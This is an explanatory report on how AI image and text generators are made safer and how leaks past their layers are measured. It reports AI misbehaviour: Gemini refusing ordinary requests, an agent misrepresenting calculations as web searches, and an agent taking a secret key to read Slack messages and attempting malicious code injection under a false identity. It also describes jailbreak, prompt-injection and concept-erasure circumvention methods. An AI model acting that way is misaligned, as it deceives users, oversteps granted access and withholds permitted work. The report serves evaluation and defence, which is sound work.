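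A reward model for pictures works much like one for text. *ImageReward* (2023) trained one on 137,000 comparisons between pictures made from the same prompt. The model predicted people's choices about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 55% for CLIP, which measures only how well a picture matches the text.

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced a way to train on such a score, called denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO). Each step in which a diffusion model removes noise also includes some randomness, so the model gives every possible next version of the picture a probability. DDPO treats each step as a decision. It scores only the finished picture, then changes the model's weights in the direction

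r × Σ ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, prompt)

Here xₜ is the unfinished picture with t steps to go, r is the reward compared with the average, and the sum runs over all the steps. ∇ is the change in the weights that raises the quantity after it fastest. If the picture scored above average, every step that led to it becomes more likely.

In one experiment, the reward measured how well another model's description of the picture matched the prompt. The image generator got better at drawing animals doing unlikely things, such as riding a bike, but its pictures also became more cartoonish. When the researchers rewarded it for drawing the right number of animals, it learned to write something resembling that number on the picture, and the checking model wrongly scored the picture as correct.

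Diffusion-DPO adapts direct preference optimisation to pairs of pictures, one preferred and one rejected. A diffusion model cannot easily calculate the probability of a whole picture, so the method measures how accurately the model estimates the noise that the training program has added to it. Let g be the amount by which training has reduced that error for a given picture. The penalty is

−log( 1 / (1 + e^(−k(g_preferred − g_rejected))) )

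where k is a constant that controls how far the model may move from its starting point. This is the same curve that InstructGPT's reward model used for differences between scores. The penalty falls as the model gets better at reconstructing the preferred picture relative to the rejected one. *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) applied the method to Stable Diffusion XL, an open-weight image generator, using 851,000 pairs chosen by users of a website. People preferred the trained model's pictures to the original's about 70% of the time.

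Later training produced larger gains on tasks that a program can check. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) used reinforcement learning on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and raised its score on a test of object counts, colours and positions from 63% to 95%. With a KL penalty, the pictures lost little quality or variety. Without one, quality fell on some tasks, and when the reward was a learned preference score, pictures made from the same prompt began to look alike. The formula for ideal training predicts this, since a weak penalty lets the highest-scoring answers crowd out the rest. Longer training with the penalty reached similar rewards while keeping the pictures varied, which stopping early could not do. Gao and colleagues had found no such advantage over early stopping in their experiments with text.

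These rewards favour pictures that people like or that follow the prompt closely, and none was designed to make a model safer. A model that follows prompts more closely may also follow harmful ones more closely. Friedrich and colleagues found that further training on attractive, safe pictures still raised unsafe output. A developer who wants preference training to prevent harm has to account for harm in the reward.

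### Changing the prompt before the model receives it

OpenAI trained DALL-E 3 on long captions, so the model works best with long prompts. ChatGPT therefore expands a short request into a detailed description before passing it on. This step also lets OpenAI change the request. ChatGPT refuses some requests, while classifiers and lists of forbidden words stop others. In the remaining requests, ChatGPT removes the names of public figures, describes branded objects in general terms and adds details about people the user described only vaguely.

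One test prompt that OpenAI generated asked for the basketball player LeBron James as a jockey, and the rewritten prompt asked for "a professional basketball player". OpenAI tested the whole set of measures on 500 artificial requests for public figures. An early version of DALL-E 3 had produced recognisable public figures in 2.5% of its pictures, and the released version produced none. If each prompt gave one picture, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%.

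OpenAI then tested 500 real user prompts that had seemed likely to produce images of public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them, the image system blocked another 29.0%, and about 0.7% produced an image of a public figure. The rest produced images without one. These results cover all the measures together, so they do not show how much the rewriting contributed.

Removing a person's name does not always stop an image generator from depicting them. OpenAI's testers could get pictures of known people by describing them without naming them. For GPT-4o, OpenAI dropped its general ban on images of public figures. The *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) explains that users may request images of adult public figures, subject to rules on content such as violence and erotica, and that public figures can opt out.

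### Demographic variety and over-correction

OpenAI had already reweighted DALL-E 2's training data to undo a bias that filtering had introduced. In July 2022 it added a technique meant to make the people in the pictures more varied. It applied this technique "at the system level" when a prompt described a person, such as a firefighter, without giving race or gender. In OpenAI's own evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change, but OpenAI did not give the rates behind that ratio.

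OpenAI also did not explain the technique. Users suspected that the company was adding words to their prompts, and tested this by asking for a person holding a sign but leaving the sign's text unfinished. Some of the signs in the resulting images included words such as "black" or "female."

With DALL-E 3, OpenAI described the rewriting openly. Early users' pictures of people had mostly looked white, young and female, so OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions to make it specify more varied people. It scored the rewritten prompts on how well they matched the behaviour it wanted:

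| ChatGPT's instructions | Second rewriting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 60.8 |
| Original | By GPT-4 | 71.6 |
| Changed | None | 64.0 |
| Changed | By GPT-4 | 75.3 |
| Changed | By a specially trained GPT-3.5 | 77.1 |

OpenAI released the version that scored 64.0, because a second rewriting would have made the system slower and more complex. The released version achieved only about a fifth of the best version's improvement. The scores are meaningful only relative to one another, and they measure changes to prompts rather than how varied the pictures were.

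The rewriting also added unwanted people. A request for tiny potato kings and their potato subjects came back with a Filipino man and a white woman among the potatoes. In another case, describing an elderly man as Japanese changed the background of the picture as well as the man. The instructions could also fail to add variety. A prompt for two people holding signs that read "we the people" got past the rewriting, and the people still looked much alike.

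Google's chatbot Gemini had the same problem on a larger scale. Google added a feature for generating pictures of people to Gemini in February 2024, and users soon found that it drew German soldiers of the Nazi era and America's founding fathers as people of various races. It also refused some ordinary requests for pictures of white people. Google suspended the feature on 22 February.

Prabhakar Raghavan, the Google executive responsible, gave two causes the next day. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but had not accounted for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended, and treated some harmless prompts as sensitive. Google did not say whether its tuning had changed the image model or only the prompts sent to it. In late August 2024, it began letting users generate pictures of people again, starting with paying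 subscribers and using a newer image model.

A rule that adds variety to the people in generated images should apply only when the prompt leaves their appearance open. "A doctor" does this, but "the founding fathers" implies race without mentioning it. OpenAI tested both kinds of prompt in 2025. When the user had not specified people's appearance, DALL-E 3 drew men in 86% of its pictures of single people, and GPT-4o did so in 79%. The share who looked white fell from 90% to 67%. When historical or factual context determined people's appearance, DALL-E 3 drew them correctly 92% of the time and GPT-4o 97%. Both variety and accuracy improved, so developers do not have to sacrifice one for the other.

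The 86% figure also shows how much measured bias depends on the prompts. OpenAI had found that the people in early users' DALL-E 3 pictures were mostly female, but in the later test, which used prompts such as "a doctor" and "a happy person", DALL-E 3 drew mostly men.

### Steering a picture while it forms

Early versions of DALL-E 3 sometimes produced suggestive images from harmless prompts. Rewriting the prompts could not reliably prevent this because they contained nothing to remove. OpenAI therefore also used the classifier that checks finished images for sexual content to influence how images were generated.

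OpenAI built this classifier by putting a small model on top of CLIP. It first labelled training pictures according to whether their prompts broke the rules, but forbidden prompts often produced harmless pictures, so OpenAI corrected many of the labels with a Microsoft image classifier. To train its own classifier to detect small details, it pasted sexual images onto harmless pictures, covering a fifth of their area. It also pasted harmless images into other pictures in the same way, so that the classifier could not rely on detecting a pasted patch.

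The original classifier caught one of 64 difficult pictures, many of which had only a small offensive area. The improved classifier caught 50 when it examined three overlapping parts of each picture. On another test, false alarms fell from 22.3% to 10.4% while recall stayed at about 88%.

When the classifier flags a finished picture, the system starts again with the same prompt and turns on classifier guidance. OpenAI calls its version bespoke and gives no formula. In the standard method, which two OpenAI researchers published in 2021, the model's estimate of the noise becomes

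ε(x, prompt) − s × σ × ∇ log p(acceptable | x)

where x is the unfinished picture, ε is the model's own estimate, σ is the amount of noise still in the picture, and s sets the strength of the guidance. Here ∇ stands for the change to the picture that would raise the classifier's log-probability of "acceptable" fastest. The program removes the estimated noise from the picture, so subtracting this term from the estimate moves the picture towards something the classifier accepts.

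The method follows from Bayes' rule. The probability of a picture x, given that it is acceptable, is proportional to its original probability multiplied by p(acceptable | x). Guidance of strength s is meant to multiply the original probability by p(acceptable | x)^s. Ideal RLHF has the same form, with log p(acceptable | x) as the reward and 1/s as β. Unlike RLHF, guidance makes this adjustment one picture at a time and doesn't change the model's weights.

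Guidance also depends on what the classifier can recognise. In a typical two-way classifier, the push is proportional to the probability it gives to "sexual", so a picture at 90% gets 90 times as strong a push as one at 1%, other things being equal. A picture that the classifier misses at the end never gets a second run. The main benefit of guidance over simple blocking is that someone who asked for a picture of a picnic gets one instead of a refusal.

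OpenAI reports that the rate of unintended sexual or borderline pictures "dropped to 0.7%" on prompts chosen because they tended to produce such pictures. It gives no earlier rate, so the size of the drop is unknown. Other measures also changed between the early and released versions, so guidance may account for only part of the drop.

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, give both rates for a related method that needs no classifier. They wrote a list of unwanted subjects, including hate, violence and nudity, and had Stable Diffusion estimate the noise three times at each step: with the user's prompt, with the list, and with no text. The combined estimate is

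ε₀ + s(ε_prompt − ε₀) − sμ(ε_unsafe − ε₀)

where ε₀ is the estimate with no text. The second term moves the picture towards the prompt, and the third moves it away from the list. The multiplier μ is zero for parts of the picture that do not seem to be heading towards an unwanted subject. The method can also wait a few steps before it starts, so that the overall composition stays the same.

The researchers collected 4,703 prompts that real users had written and that were likely to produce inappropriate pictures, and made ten pictures from each. When the generator was not steered, two automatic classifiers flagged 39% of the pictures as inappropriate. A strong steering setting reduced this to 13%, and the strongest to 9%. The true rate at the strongest setting may be lower, because the researchers think most of the pictures flagged there were false alarms. Only 1.5% of the prompts contained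 language that an automatic rater classed as toxic, so blocking offensive words would have achieved little.

This kind of steering depends on the model having learned what unsafe pictures look like, so Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing all such pictures from the training data. Some chatbot researchers make the same argument about toxic text. Someone with the model's weights could turn the steering off, or reverse it to get more unsafe pictures.

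DALL-E 3's classifier guidance may not work in OpenAI's newer image generators. It acts on a noise estimate, which an autoregressive model such as GPT-4o does not make while it chooses each piece of a picture. A developer could adjust the probabilities of the pieces instead, but a classifier would have to judge the picture before most of it existed. GPT-4o may still use diffusion at the end, because one of OpenAI's sample pictures shows a whiteboard diagram in which a diffusion stage turns the model's output into pixels. But much of the content may already be fixed by then. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI describes refusing requests and blocking inputs and outputs, but does not mention guidance.

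### Editing the model so that prompts lead elsewhere

Prompt rewriting and guidance work only while the developer runs the system. For models that other people will download, a developer can try to change the weights so that unwanted prompts produce harmless output. Kong and Chaudhuri (2023) call this data redaction in *Data Redaction from Conditional Generative Models*, although it edits the model, not the training data.

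Their method changes only the conditioning network, the part of the model that turns a prompt into numbers for the part that draws. Let H(c) be those numbers for prompt c, and let ĉ be a harmless replacement for c. The edited network H′ should satisfy

H′(c) = H(ĉ) if c is unwanted, and H′(c) = H(c) otherwise.

In a simple model that draws digits on request, the researchers could calculate the new weights exactly. For larger models, they trained the new network to meet both conditions as closely as possible, with a setting that controls how much each counts.

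One test of this method used an older kind of image generator that draws birds. To remove blue birds, the edit made prompts containing "blue" give the same result as if they said "red" instead. The share of pictures that matched the replacement caption better than the original rose from 3.2% to 89.7%. For three other edits, such as removing long beaks and white bellies, the basic method reached between 72% and 84%. Each edit took about half an hour on one graphics processor, whereas training the original model took more than a day.

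The part of the model that draws was unchanged and could still draw blue birds, so other wordings could bring them back. Kong and Chaudhuri wrote a program that replaced words in an unwanted prompt one at a time, trying 32 random words in each of 16 rounds and keeping the best. It recovered the removed feature in 35.5% of cases for blue birds and 65.7% for birds with blue or red wings. An earlier editing method did worse, with the program succeeding in 81% to 97% of cases. Some successes needed little attack, since even before it, about 10% of the pictures for "blue" prompts and 28% for the wing prompts did not match the replacement caption better than the original.

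The method also covers only prompts that someone has identified as unwanted. Kong and Chaudhuri note that the prompt "a day in the park" might occasionally produce a violent picture, which their edit would not prevent.

Later work found the same weakness in edits to modern diffusion models. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) examined seven ways of removing a concept, such as nudity or an artist's style. For each, the researchers found an artificial "word", a set of numbers used in place of text, that made the edited model draw the concept again without any change to its weights. *When Are Concepts Erased from Diffusion Models?* (2025) tested edited models with more than prompts, including by giving them part of a picture to complete and by using classifier guidance to steer them towards the concept developers had tried to remove. Some models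 that resisted adversarial prompts still drew the concept in these tests.

Removed content can also return when nobody is trying to recover it. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) reports that some models began to draw a removed concept again after further training on apparently unrelated pictures. Developers often update models this way after release, so those who rely on an edit have to test for the removed content after every update.

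## How much harmful output gets past all the layers

Filtering, training, steering and blocking each miss some harmful material, and users see what gets past all four. Developers estimate the amount in several ways, and the results depend heavily on the test. For example, two OpenAI tests of the same model gave failure rates for forbidden sexual content that differed by a factor of more than 70.

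### What each kind of test can show

Adversarial tests use prompts that people or programs wrote to provoke violations. They are good for comparing models, because every model can get the same prompts, and they expose weaknesses that ordinary users would seldom find. But the failure rate depends on the attackers' skill and does not measure how often real users try such prompts.

OpenAI also tests its text models on Production Benchmarks, a set of difficult conversations from real use in which its existing models had not yet responded ideally. The requests are realistic, but models fail on them much more often than in average use. Selecting conversations this way can also make a new model look better than it is, because a new model that fails as often as the old one, but on different conversations, will score better on a set built from the old one's failures.

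OpenAI estimates failure rates in everyday use by replaying ordinary past conversations with the new model. This works for fairly common problems but not for very rare ones, which may be the most dangerous.

### Adversarial requests for pictures

In September 2026, OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.5 and its checks with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. These are the results for GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two models behind the product. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the unsafe pictures shown as a share of all cases that did not end in a safe picture:

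| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Share that got through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 5% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 0.6% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 3% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 4% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 0% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 5% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 4% |
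| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 6% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 22% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 6% |

The last column better shows how well the checks worked, because there is nothing to catch in a safe picture. The checks stopped nearly all the sexual content but let through more than a fifth of the cases involving wrongdoing. Pictures that help with a crime may be harder to recognise, since a forged receipt, for example, looks much like a real one.

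The true miss rate is probably higher than 5%, because the blocked cases include requests that the system refused before drawing anything, and some of those might have produced a safe picture. Leaving them out would make the unsafe pictures a larger share of the remaining cases.

Some categories are also small. The percentages for wrongdoing are consistent with 245 prompts, with 25 blocked and 7 unsafe pictures shown. Based on only those 32 cases, the true share that gets through could be from about 9% to 40%. The percentages for extremism are consistent with only 39 prompts and no failures, so the true failure rate could still be around 7%.

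On the same test, the other new model, Flare, showed unsafe pictures for 1.41% of prompts, and the older Images 2.0 for 1.64%. None of the differences between the new models and the old one is statistically significant. Comparing figures from different system cards is even riskier. OpenAI's April results for Images 2.0 put undetected unsafe pictures at 0.9%, about half the September figure, so the test or the system must have changed in between.

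None of these rates can be applied to everyday use, because most people do not write prompts like the ones tested. When Images 2.5 came out, people were making more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's models, according to *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.5 with faster generation and precise editing* (2026). If every request resembled the test prompts, a rate of 1.09% would mean about 33 million unsafe images a week. If one in a thousand did, the figure would be about 33,000, plus any unsafe images that came from harmless prompts. OpenAI gives no estimate of the real share.

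The scores in this section are for models released up to September 2026. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists newer cards, including ones for Images 2.6 and GPT-6.1 Terra.

### Difficult conversations and attacks in text

OpenAI runs its main tests of forbidden text on the model alone, so the outer classifiers might still stop output that fails them. The Production Benchmarks score is the share of responses that contain nothing OpenAI's policy forbids. In OpenAI's tests of July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored at least 93% in seven of eight categories, including hate, self-harm and help with violent crime. It scored 70.8% in the eighth, gore, down from 80.0% for GPT-5.5. The gore category covers graphic descriptions, not practical help with violence, so failures in it are usually less dangerous than failures in some of the others.

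In August, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's everyday model with a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol. The new version scored significantly worse than the old model on gore (76.5% against 82.7%) and sexual content (91.4% against 97.0%). OpenAI applies an extra check outside the model, which is meant to make up for the weaker model by keeping graphic erotica from reaching users. The published score for sexual content leaves out this check, so it does not show how well the check works.

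OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did as well as GPT-5.6 Sol or better on all these measures. The largest gains were against adversarial prompts. OpenAI had attacker models, including one called GPT-Red, write prompts meant to get past earlier GPT models. These are the shares of attacks that each model refused, including GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models that followed Astra later in September:

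| Subject | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe risk | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

The comparison exaggerates the gap between generations, because the attackers were trying to defeat the older models. In ordinary use, GPT-5.6 Sol would have helped with fewer than 94% of dangerous biology requests.

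Still, Astra learned to refuse more than the particular attacks in its training data. Half the prompts came from a new attacker, one that OpenAI had not used to generate that data. Astra refused 91.5% of the cybersecurity prompts overall, so even if it refused every one in the other half, it must have refused at least 83% of those from the new attacker. By the same reasoning, it refused at least 94% of the new attacker's high-risk biology prompts.

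At a failure rate of 8.5%, an attacker who tried ten random prompts from the cybersecurity set would still have a 59% chance of getting at least one past the model's own refusals. The outer classifiers would then have to stop it.

### Harmless requests that get refused

A model can score well on such tests by refusing more requests of every kind, including legitimate ones. OpenAI says this may explain some of GPT-6 Luna's high scores.

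OpenAI found that, across a wide range of sensitive topics, Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. In biology, however, the share of unsafe responses to the most severe requests fell from 5.7% to 0.2%, while the share of harmless requests wrongly refused rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. SecureBio's outside test showed the same trade-off.

Those figures count refusals in tests, but outer safeguards can also interrupt ordinary work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned before the release that the safeguards would at first cause more friction than the company ultimately intends, and that they might slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. OpenAI had said that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, but that figure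 does not show how much of the blocked activity was harmful.

### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to estimate everyday failure rates before a model's release. OpenAI samples recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details and cuts each one off after a message from the user. The new model writes the next reply, and a grading model labels it. The share of replies labelled bad is the predicted failure rate. After release, OpenAI grades real conversations the same way and compares the two rates.

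It tried this forecasting method on about 1.3 million conversations with models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, covering August 2025 to March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of bad behaviour. The median forecast error was a factor of 1.5, too high or too low. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000 messages, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or about 6.7.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared simulated deployment with the Production Benchmarks, OpenAI's usual test on difficult conversations. Where the real rate of a problem changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, while the Production Benchmarks did so in 7, which is close to chance. A higher score on the Production Benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that users will encounter a problem less often.

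A harder baseline for the simulation to beat is the assumption that rates will stay the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts were closer to the actual rates than this baseline in only 11 of 20 categories, and no better on average. They were closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. The method is therefore most useful for spotting changes in how common a problem is.

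It can also reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. GPT-5.1 used its browser tool to do sums and presented this as a web search, a behaviour OpenAI calls calculator hacking. OpenAI's automated audit later found this behaviour in the simulated replies, so the method would have caught it before release. It was the only new kind of misbehaviour OpenAI identified in the conversations it studied.

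Calculator hacking also produced the worst forecast for GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 messages and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that behave differently. Better engineering could reduce these errors. Changes in what users ask contributed less.

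Models rarely seem to detect that a simulated conversation is a test, which is one advantage of simulation over traditional tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, but almost 100% of traditional tests. Traditional tests would therefore be more likely to miss a model that behaves well only when it detects a test.

The method cannot measure behaviour that occurs less often than about once in 200,000 messages. A service with hundreds of millions of users could still produce such behaviour every day. The ChatGPT study also left out business customers, conversations with attached files and anyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. It replayed only one reply at a time, so it could miss harm that builds up over a long exchange.

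Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI ran the simulation on it, again without the outer safeguards, and forecast that about 8.6 replies per 100,000 would break the harassment policy. It also forecast that, compared with GPT-5.5, forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and bad responses on mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. These small changes may be partly due to chance, because OpenAI tested several categories without correcting for the number of comparisons.

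On the Production Benchmarks, the same model failed 5.2% of the conversations about sexual content, about 74 times the simulated rate. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly better than GPT-5.5 on these difficult conversations but worse in the simulation. Only the simulation is meant to estimate what an average user will get.

To test Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' programming tasks in Codex, with another model simulating the tools' responses. OpenAI flagged seriously unwanted actions in 34 tasks (0.063%), compared with 73 (0.135%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of Astra's flagged tasks, a user had asked for help with duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Astra's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. But when OpenAI excluded tasks where either model's reasoning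 mentioned this possibility, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol.

### Tests by outsiders

Outside testers sometimes find failures where a developer's own test shows none. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking exercises and planted an easier target outside the assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked that target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. The UK AI Security Institute then ran a similar test, using simulated exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and the rules did not mention it. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions against outsiders, such as trying to slip harmful code into an open-source project under a false identity. When the rules explicitly prohibited internet use, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

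No real project was involved, and Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so the result may overstate what it would do in reality. Still, it shows that a score of zero on one scenario guarantees little about another. In a separate analysis of cheating by AI agents, the institute (UK AISI) treats its measured rates as lower bounds because the language model that reviews each run may miss some cases.

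Attacks are also more likely to get through when attackers can try repeatedly. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or file for an AI agent to read and obey. In OpenAI's internal test, Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, used 1,810 attacks selected from its public competitions and estimated how often at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. Its estimates were 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests used different attacks, but repetition alone would account for part of the gap between Astra's two results. If each attempt had the 0.21% success rate from OpenAI's test, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time.

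Gray Swan (2025) reported on an earlier competition, with prizes worth $171,800, in which participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in about a month. About 3.4% of the attempts worked, or 62,000 in total.

In biology, OpenAI's and SecureBio's results differ largely because their tests count different things. OpenAI rated 99.8% of Astra's responses to the most severe requests as safe, without the outer classifiers. SecureBio's figure was 82.9%, even with the safeguards on. SecureBio counts only refusals, whereas OpenAI also accepts answers that leave out the dangerous part. So the remaining 17.1% in SecureBio's test are not all dangerous answers, though some may be.

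OpenAI also focused on universal jailbreaks, which are adversarial methods that work on many forbidden requests. Four private organisations looked for them in Astra with its safeguards on, and could see which stage had blocked each attempt. None found one that both gave broad access to forbidden help and left the model's skills intact. In its own searches, OpenAI could also use Astra's private reasoning and the internal policies. It found new methods that produced help with exploits, then added countermeasures. When a group of testers finds no such jailbreak, the result may therefore reflect their limited access as well as the strength of the safeguards.

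CybersecAsia describes a 2026 investigation, reported by the BBC, in which researchers got violent and sexualised images from ChatGPT by making small changes to a harmless, humorous prompt. They never openly asked for such content. The investigation shows that harmful images can get past the safeguards, but it gives no rate to compare with the 1.09% in OpenAI's card.

### When miss rates multiply

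Suppose one layer misses 10% of harmful requests and the next misses 5%. If the second layer is equally likely to miss a request whether or not the first one did, the two together miss 10% × 5% = 0.5%. Without that assumption, the calculation is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

and the last factor can be anything from 0 to 50% in this example. The combined miss rate could then be as high as 5%, in which case the first layer adds nothing.

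Suppose the two layers share a blind spot, and 4% of harmful requests use a disguise that neither recognises. The first layer misses another 6% of harmful requests for other reasons, and the second another 1%, so their separate miss rates are still 10% and 5%. Even if those other misses are independent, the combined miss rate is just over 4%, about eight times the 0.5% found by multiplying the two rates. An attacker who finds the disguise will use it every time, and the layers will stop none of that attacker's requests.

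OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 is unusual in measuring two layers on the same pictures. OpenAI ran adversarial prompts in the standard mode and in a thinking mode, which reasons and uses tools before drawing. A grading model picked out the pictures that broke the rules, and OpenAI recorded whether the check on the prompt and the check on the picture would each have caught them:

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
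|---|---|---|
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 of 3,112 (22.0%) | 464 of 6,944 (6.7%) |
| Missed by the prompt check | 22.8% | 52.2% |
| Missed by the picture check | 12.7% | 23.1% |
| Missed by both, if independent | 2.9% | 12.0% |
| Missed by both, as measured | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Undetected, as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

In standard mode, 27 forbidden pictures went undetected, compared with about 20 expected if the two checks' misses were independent. The prompt check caught 77% of all forbidden pictures but only 69% of those the picture check missed, so the two checks' misses overlap somewhat. In thinking mode, their misses were close to independent.

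The near-independence is encouraging, but the test could not detect every weakness the checks share. The grader decided which pictures broke the rules by a consensus of ten judgements, and repeating a judgement reduces random mistakes but not systematic ones. If the grader and both checks all missed some kind of harmful picture, those pictures would have counted as safe and would not be among the 685.

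Developers can try to make the layers fail in different cases. For biology, OpenAI trains Astra's refusals separately from its classifiers for this reason. The layers also check different things. For example, a check on the finished picture can catch blood that the prompt called "red liquid". But if the same company writes the policy behind every layer, a harm missing from that policy will pass through all of them.

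### Dividing the credit between the layers

The Images 2.0 figures show that how much a layer removes depends on which other layers are in place. Without either check, 22.0% of the standard mode's pictures would have been unsafe. Adding only the prompt check would reduce this by 17.0 percentage points. If the picture check is already in place, adding the prompt check removes just 1.9 points, because the picture check has caught most of the same cases. Likewise, the picture check removes 19.2 points on its own but 4.1 when added to the prompt check.

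Improving an early layer can also make the later ones look worse. OpenAI trained the thinking mode to turn harmful requests into acceptable pictures, using ChatGPT's safe-completion approach. The thinking mode produced forbidden pictures less than a third as often as the standard mode. But the checks missed 12.5% of its forbidden pictures, compared with 3.9% of the standard mode's, so almost the same share of unsafe pictures got through. If the checks had missed only 3.9% in the thinking mode too, the final rate would have been about 0.26% instead of 0.84%.

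A likely reason is that the training dealt with the obvious requests, which the checks would have caught anyway, and left the ones that were hard to recognise. The modes also differ in other ways, and longer preparation may make pictures harder to classify. Either way, a developer cannot assume that a classifier's miss rate on one model will hold for a safer one.

The balance between safe pictures and blocking also varies by subject. On sexual prompts, Images 2.5 produced a safe picture only 10.4% of the time, so nearly all the protection came from blocking. On hateful prompts, it produced a safe picture 87.7% of the time, and the checks blocked only 11.9%. A safe picture can result from the model's training or from a prompt too weak to provoke a harmful one, and the published figures do not separate the two.

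For the text models, the tests without outer safeguards measure only the model itself, so a better classifier can't explain Astra's rise from 59.0% to 91.5% on the cybersecurity attacks. OpenAI credits its new robustness training, but it also changed the pretraining data and made the model more capable. It reports no version of Astra with only one of these changes.

Data filtering is the layer whose effect is hardest to measure. Developers can switch off a classifier and repeat a test within hours, but to test a data filter they have to pretrain a second model without it. Friedrich and colleagues were able to do this with small image generators. OpenAI would have to repeat the most expensive stage of development to find out how much harm its filter had prevented in a model trained on more than 10 trillion tokens.
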